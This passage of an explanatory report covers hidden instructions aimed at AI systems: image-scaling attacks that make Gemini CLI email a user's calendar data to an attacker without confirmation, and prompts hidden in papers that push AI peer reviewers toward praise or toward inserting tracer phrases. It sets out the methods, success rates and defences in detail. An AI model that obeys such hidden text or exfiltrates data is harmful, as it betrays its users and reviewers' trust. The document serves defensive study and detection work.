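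All these transfer results are for uncompressed photos. Compression at quality 90 reduced PrivMark's suppression by 9 points on the model it was made for. That is more than its entire gain over noise on any of the three commercial models with LLaVA-1.5 as the source. Compression might reduce suppression less on the commercial models, but at present there is little reason to expect protection from a commercial assistant that reads a photo after a website has compressed it.

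### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Written words transfer between models far more easily, because every capable vision-language model can read. All the models tested in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) could recognise text in a picture, but only the larger ones, such as LLaVA-72B and GPT-4o, also followed an instruction in it correctly. Someone who writes an instruction in a picture needs no surrogate model, but people can usually read the instruction too.

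Image scaling gets around this. Systems often shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and some shrinking methods use only a small share of the original pixels. The drawing shows a picture of 6 by 6 pixels, all white except for four black ones.

```
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ ■ □ □ ■ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ ■ □ □ ■ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
```

Suppose a 6 by 6 pixel image is white except for a black pixel in the middle of each 3 by 3 block. If a program shrinks it to 2 by 2 pixels by keeping only those middle pixels, the result is entirely black, although 32 of the 36 original pixels were white. Shrinking a large photo to a tenth of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in a hundred, so someone hiding a signal in it can leave the other 99 unchanged.

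This effect is called aliasing. To record a regular pattern faithfully, a program has to sample it at least twice per repeat. The pattern above repeats every three pixels and the program also samples every three pixels, so it gets only one sample per repeat and records something that looks nothing like the original.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced image-scaling attacks, which another group had discovered, to this cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). They show that methods that blend neighbouring pixels can have the same weakness, because the blending window may be narrower than the jump to the next sample. In their example, bilinear scaling, a common method, shrinks a row of nine pixels to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth input pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six have no effect. Averaging every pixel in a block equally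 would shrink the 6 by 6 picture to a very light grey, 227 out of 255.

The attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the final size, but nothing about the model. In 2020 the aim was to fool image classifiers, for instance with a photo of a cat that became a dog when shrunk. Quiring and colleagues point out that this would work even on a classifier that resists every ordinary perturbation, because the classifier receives a clear picture of a dog.

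### Gemini and the stolen calendar

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling to give hidden instructions to AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes its demonstration on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploads a harmless-looking picture. Gemini CLI shrinks it, and the model reads text that wasn't visible at full size. The assistant follows the text and sends the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address through the automation service Zapier, without asking for confirmation.

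Trail of Bits also got the technique to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. It expects many more systems to be affected. Shrinking methods with the same name differ between software libraries, so the researchers first had to use test images to work out which version each system used.

Users had little chance of noticing the attack. The command-line tool shows no preview, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, and Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size image while the model receives the smaller one.

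Google acknowledged the research but did not accept that its default configuration is vulnerable. According to AllMind, a market-analysis site, the company said the risk depends on a user switching off safeguards. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of Zapier's connector, which tells Gemini CLI to approve every action without asking. Both statements can be true because they concern different products' defaults. A user who follows the connector's standard setup may switch off Google's safeguard without realising it. Google's response also addresses only the theft. An assistant that asks before every action will still describe a picture wrongly if it reads text that the user can't see.

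### Defences against scaling images

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a system has to shrink them, it should show the user exactly what the model will see. The company considers the strongest defence to be a rule that text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. That rule would also cover instructions hidden in other ways. The company advises against relying on the least vulnerable shrinking method, because attacks aren't limited to the three common methods its own tool covers.

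Quiring and colleagues are more optimistic about fixing the shrinking step itself. Like the hider, a defender can calculate which pixels the program will read, and can clean only those before shrinking the picture. In the small grid, this means replacing the four black pixels with values that fit their white neighbours. They report that this stopped the attacks even when the hider knew about the defence.

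*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a 2022 paper, found that most existing scaling defences fail once the attacker also exploits the model behind them. The shrunken image then doesn't need to show a different picture. It only needs a perturbation that fools the classifier, which the attacker can optimise through the shrinking step and the defence together. It's less clear that this helps someone who wants to deliver a readable sentence, because a defence that cleans the pixels still destroys the lettering.

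Detection has worked better for image-scaling attacks than for most hidden signals. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) found that attacks that change the whole downscaled image can be caught reliably, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. Their methods also did well when only a small part of the image was changed, as with a short line of text.

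A newer type of image hides text without aliasing. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues had an image generator work lettering into the coarse light and dark areas of textured scenes such as foliage. Four commercial models missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but read it after reduction to 64 by 64 in 58.75% of cases on average. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336, so the method mainly threatens systems that read tiny thumbnails. At full size, the test checked only whether models could read the text, and the paper doesn't claim that people would miss it.

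JPEG compression, blurring and median filtering made no difference to how well these pictures worked. In a separate test on an open model, the attack success rate was 68% without any processing and 67 to 69% with it. These operations remove fine detail, but the lettering is coarse. Zhao and colleagues got better results with ScaleGuard, which reads a picture at full size and in nine smaller versions and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the small ones. It reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the hider had retrained on pictures that got past the detector. ScaleGuard rejected none of 110 clean pictures, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.7%, and it has to run its detector ten times for every picture.

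A model that reads a hidden instruction may also not follow it. In a test that put 300 such pictures on web pages used by two AI agents, GPT-4o noticed the hidden text in 30% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 68%. GPT-4o took an action that served whoever hid the text in 11 cases, compared with 5 for baseline pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 12, compared with 7. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

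### Knowing the pipeline and having a larger budget

Shrinking a photo slightly does PrivMark little harm, but stronger processing erodes it. In a scaling image, shrinking reveals the hidden picture, which depends on the hider knowing which pixels the program will read. If the four black pixels in the grid were each one place further to the right, the program would read only white and the shrunken picture would be blank, even though the hider had changed just as many pixels by just as much.

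A larger budget does little to make up for lacking this knowledge. With a budget of 26 levels, PrivMark still lost two thirds of its refusals to JPEG at quality 50, and even without compression, refusals stopped rising at 8 levels. VETO's cloaks against image editing survived JPEG well only when the optimisation included compression (expectation over transformation). Xing and colleagues name including compression as a next step but haven't tried it.

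An attacker can also learn about the pipeline from the target model's responses. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a system that makes a scaling image and revises it based on those responses. The system succeeded 84.5% of the time across different reduction factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

Someone hiding a signal can do without much of this knowledge if they drop the limit on pixel changes, though the signal is then no longer strictly invisible. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) put a natural-looking patch in the camera view of two robot-control models. After JPEG compression at quality 10, the simulated robots still failed 90% of their tasks with one model and 100% with the other.

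Thieves can learn the pipeline more easily than photo owners, who can't know which model will read a posted picture. A thief picks one service and can test a picture on it before sending it. But if the company changes how it shrinks images, existing scaling images can immediately become useless.

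## Hidden text in papers sent to peer reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences send each submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, whose reviews largely determine whether it is published. Some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and submit its response as their review, often against the rules. Authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get a good review from the chatbot, and conference organisers have hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use one. As with instructions written in pictures, neither group needs a surrogate model. Both depend on the program that turns the PDF into text before the model reads it.

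### Authors who asked for praise

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to language models in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical wordings and found 18 such papers, with the instructions in white or microscopic type. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

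One author planned to withdraw the paper, and another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used a chatbot, for instance by making it review a different paper, whereas all the prompts found helped the author. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Eighteen is a lower limit, since authors can delete the text before they post a paper publicly.

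Authors were still hiding prompts in their papers in November 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, searched a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore" and found an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal's version of that paper doesn't contain the text. A biomechanics journal published another paper with its hidden prompt still in it, and the publisher has since retracted the paper.

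### Whether the prompts work

Controlled tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of the real prompts, which asked for a positive review without any negatives, in white text to two rejected papers. They then asked GPT-4o five times for a review and a rating out of ten. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o had already rated both papers so highly that the prompt could hardly raise the score. Prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, with tags meant to catch the model's attention, generally worked on 26 rejected papers.

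Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5-mini gave 54% of them an accepting score, while human reviewers had given accepting scores 43% of the time. Adding a sentence before the text that called the paper really good and asked for high scores raised GPT-5-mini's share to 100%, and a sentence calling the paper bad lowered it to 0%. Three open models hardly reacted (Llama 3.1 went from 14% to 17%), but more than half of their ratings were numbers that don't exist on the review form.

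The largest test of newer models is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models reviewed 898 papers with and without a hidden order to give only a positive review. For papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the order, the table gives the share that rose to 8 or more with it, as a range across three sets of conference papers.

| Model | Low-scored papers raised to 8 or more |
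|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63–69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–5% |

The paper's text gives 71% for Gemini 3 Flash, higher than any of the three figures in its table. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, was as easy to sway as its predecessors, so a model's maker seems to matter more than its age. The wording and position of the hidden instruction also matter. With Gemini 3 Flash, placing it at the end of a paper raised 87% of low-scored papers to 8 or more, a much stronger effect than placing it at the top or in the middle.

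GPT-5-mini was completely steerable in Keuper's test and nearly unaffected in the later test by Li and colleagues. The later test required a score of 8, while Keuper's required only a 6, which explains part of the difference. The position of the sentence probably explains more. Keuper put it at the start of the message to the model, where the reviewer's own request might go, while Li and colleagues hid it inside the paper. Keuper's figures are therefore closer to an upper limit. The reviewer's request also matters. When Lin explicitly asked a chatbot for critical comments, the hidden prompts changed nothing.

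### What a PDF reader passes to the model

A PDF file consists largely of instructions for drawing characters at a given position in a given font, size and colour. A person can't see white text on a white page, but a text-extraction program usually ignores how characters look and extracts that text like any other.

Keuper checked which programs pass hidden text on. ChatGPT's website and PyMuPDF, a common extraction library, kept both white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini website dropped both. Mistral OCR, a document reader, kept both when given the PDF and dropped both when given an image of the page. Software that reads an image of the page gets roughly what a person would see, so a reviewer could remove white or tiny text by converting every page to an image first, without knowing whether the paper contains any. An extraction program either keeps hidden text or drops it, whereas JPEG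 compression weakens a cloak gradually.

Authors and organisers can also hide text without making it faint. A font file contains a table that links each character code to a drawn shape. Li and colleagues altered this table so that the codes for their hidden instruction appeared on the page as harmless text, such as a copyright notice. A person sees the notice, but a program that extracts the text gets the instruction.

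Even after extraction, hidden text may not reach the model. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su et al., 2026) describes how chatbots commonly process an uploaded PDF. The software cuts off the end of very long documents and deletes repeated text, headers and watermarks. It then splits the rest into passages and gives the model those that best match the user's question. An instruction repeated five times in the same words may be deleted as a duplicate, and one on the last page may be cut off.

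Ma and colleagues designed hidden text for organisers with these steps in mind. They varied the wording and scattered copies among the paper's own text, for example as invisible lines directly under visible ones. In tests on the websites of five chatbot companies in early 2026, instructions to include certain phrases worked in up to 84% of cases, and instructions to refuse or warn the user worked in up to 76%.

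Converting a paper to another format can expose hidden text to people. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts the papers he reviews into Word documents, and doing so revealed some hidden prompts, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

A more systematic check compares the extracted text with the rendered page. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hidden instructions in manuscripts, describes a tool called PhantomLint that does this. It extracts each block of text from the file, then runs character-recognition software on an image of the same block. Where the two versions differ, the file probably contains something a reader can't see, and a second program checks whether it looks like an instruction. PhantomLint's developers ran it on more than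 3,000 documents, including all the papers from ICML 2025, and reported very few false alarms. It is slow on large collections and depends on how well the software recognises letters. It would also flag text that organisers had hidden, so reviewers can use it to find and remove an organiser's trap.

### Random phrases as evidence

Conference organisers want to know whether a reviewer used a chatbot, but a false accusation can do serious harm. Programs that judge whether text sounds machine-written often can't tell a review written by a chatbot from one written by a person and polished by a chatbot. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) therefore hid an instruction in the paper that tells the chatbot to include a particular phrase in its review. The organisers choose the phrase and later look for it in the reviews.

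They tried three kinds of phrase. The first was an opening of five set words, with 1,200 possible versions. The second was one of 1,000 rare technical terms. The third was an invented citation combining one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years, for 109,989 possibilities. The table gives the share of reviews that contained the invented citation, by model and hiding method. "Symbol font" means the instruction appears on the page as meaningless symbols.

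| Model | White text | Symbol font | Small French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 87% | 96% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 3% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 57% | 96% |

Gemini followed white text every time and the symbol font almost never. A program that reads the page as an image would miss the white text, and one that simply copies out the characters would get both, so the pattern fits neither. In Keuper's test, however, Gemini's website dropped white text, so the same company's products may read PDFs differently.

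When another model paraphrased the review, the invented citation survived 94 to 100% of the time, while the five-word opening never did. When asked whether a paper contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o identified the citation request in only 19% of cases, and it sometimes noticed the instruction and followed it anyway. The method was weaker against a reviewer who removes the last page, where the instruction normally sits. When Rao and colleagues moved the instruction to an earlier page, it worked in 46% of cases in one test and 21% in another.

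The statistics rest on the random draw. Suppose a person writes a review that happens to contain $m$ of the $N$ possible phrases. The organisers drew their phrase without regard to the review, so the chance that it is one of those $m$ is $m/N$, whatever the person's style. The chance of at least one false flag among all the reviews, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most the sum of these chances:

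$$P(\text{any false flag})\;\le\;\sum_{i}\frac{m_i}{N}$$

ICLR's 28,028 reviews from 2024 contained an average of 0.025 citations from the list of possible ones, or about 700 in total. Dividing by the 109,989 possible citations gives an overall false-positive rate of at most about 0.6%. The standard Bonferroni correction for multiple tests would not work here. Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require a false-positive probability below one in 2.8 million for each review, which a single phrase from a list of 109,989 can't achieve.

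The rare technical terms did much worse because an average review contained almost five of them, which would bring the expected number of false flags to about 130. The method can still keep its guarantee by setting aside the reviews and phrases that cause the most trouble before anyone looks at which phrases the organisers drew. But keeping the error rate at 5% meant discarding 3,441 reviews, and the test then caught only 1% of the machine-written reviews.

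### ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, used this method in 2026. Its reviewers worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models, and the permissive one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describe making a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drawing two at random for each paper. They then added text that human readers couldn't see to each submitted PDF, instructing a language model to use both phrases in its review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the conference, says that only papers under the conservative policy carried the instruction. But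 it also reports that the test flagged reviews written under the permissive policy, so at least some of those papers must have carried it too.

The dictionary allows about 14.4 billion pairs, which is why the organisers put the odds of any given pair at less than one in ten billion. The payload is the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 34 bits. This is tiny for a PDF, which can deliver whole sentences to the model intact, and it is close to the estimate of 27 bits for steering a model through a picture. The organisers know which paper each review belongs to, so the 34 bits don't have to identify the paper and serve only to make a chance match unlikely.

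The organisers put the family-wise error rate at 0.0001 for the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. If they used the same kind of calculation as Rao and colleagues, the reviews must have contained about 1.4 million pairs of dictionary phrases, an average of 27 per review. A review with eight dictionary phrases has 28 pairs. Of the 34 bits, the number of reviews uses up about 16 and the pairs within each review about 5. The remaining 13 correspond to odds of one in 10,000.

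The error rate covers only reviews that contain both phrases by coincidence. A reviewer might also notice the hidden text and quote it in a complaint, which would put both phrases in the review, so a person checked every flagged review.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML requires many authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this rule. The organisers rejected the 497 papers that these 398 reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions, and deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers, each of whom had more than half of their reviews flagged.

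### What the count leaves out

In experiments shortly before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, much more often than models obeyed demands for praise in the tests of the GPT-5 family. One likely reason is that adding two harmless phrases doesn't conflict with anything the reviewer has asked for. But when Ma and colleagues tested Rao and colleagues' technique on chatbot websites at about the same time, they got the requested phrases in only 16% of cases, and in none after simple cleaning of the PDF. They may have worded and placed the instruction differently from the organisers.

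At 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would correspond to about 990 reviews by reviewers who uploaded a PDF. That estimate holds only if everyone pasted the chatbot's answer unchanged, and the organisers know that many didn't. They write that the method "is not a difficult measure to circumvent", and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. By their account, it may catch only the most careless use. A reviewer could delete the instruction, rewrite the answer or ask the model about the paper without copying the model's words. Ma and colleagues removed the instruction from one ICML paper by deleting elements at the bottom of two pages in a PDF editor.

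An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that the test missed many reviewers who broke the ban. The test flagged about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban, but 22.5% of the 732 survey respondents who had worked under it said they had used a language model, and the survey left out people who had been caught. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as written by a person.

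Neither figure gives the number of missed cases. Reviewers who used a model only to polish their own sentences broke the rule without uploading the paper, and detectors often label polished text as machine-written. The survey also reached a small and unusually conscientious share of reviewers.

Under the permissive policy, 16% of the surveyed reviewers said they had used a model to draft an outline or parts of a review, which even that policy forbade. The hidden phrases appeared in about 2.9% of the reviews. The first figure counts reviewers and the second counts reviews, but they suggest that the test misses most drafting by models. Several survey respondents praised the technique but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can get around it.

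### Fixed phrases at NeurIPS 2026

The NeurIPS conference, due in December 2026, bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. Its organisers also hid instructions in the papers, but used fixed phrases. According to The Transmitter, these included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' version of her own paper.

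Fixed phrases lack ICML's guarantee about false flags because they are not drawn at random. The chance of a false flag instead depends on how often people write these words, and reviewers do write about "the claims of the paper". Rao and colleagues warn that such a test would repeatedly accuse the same innocent person if the phrase suited that person's style. A reviewer who finds the phrases can also tell the others what to delete.

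The NeurIPS text also led Auer to wrongly accuse authors. He found a hidden prompt in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw reviewers discussing it on Reddit. His assumption was reasonable, since authors had been hiding prompts in papers for more than a year and ICLR now treats this as research misconduct. Auer suspects that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee says it has been telling reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers don't contact the committee.

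Auer also objects in principle, writing that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, a co-inventor of the method and ICML's scientific integrity chair, calls the prompts "viable and feasible" and says that researchers gave ICML's use of them "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in machine-written text. ICML had the stronger argument about trust, since its reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban.

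It is less clear how much the ban improves decisions. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of ICML's papers to one policy or the other. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers broke the rules under both policies, so the trial compares the policies as reviewers actually followed them and can't show what would happen if everyone complied.

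The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. The article, published in the summer of 2026 before the conference, includes no figures on how many reviewers the phrases had caught.
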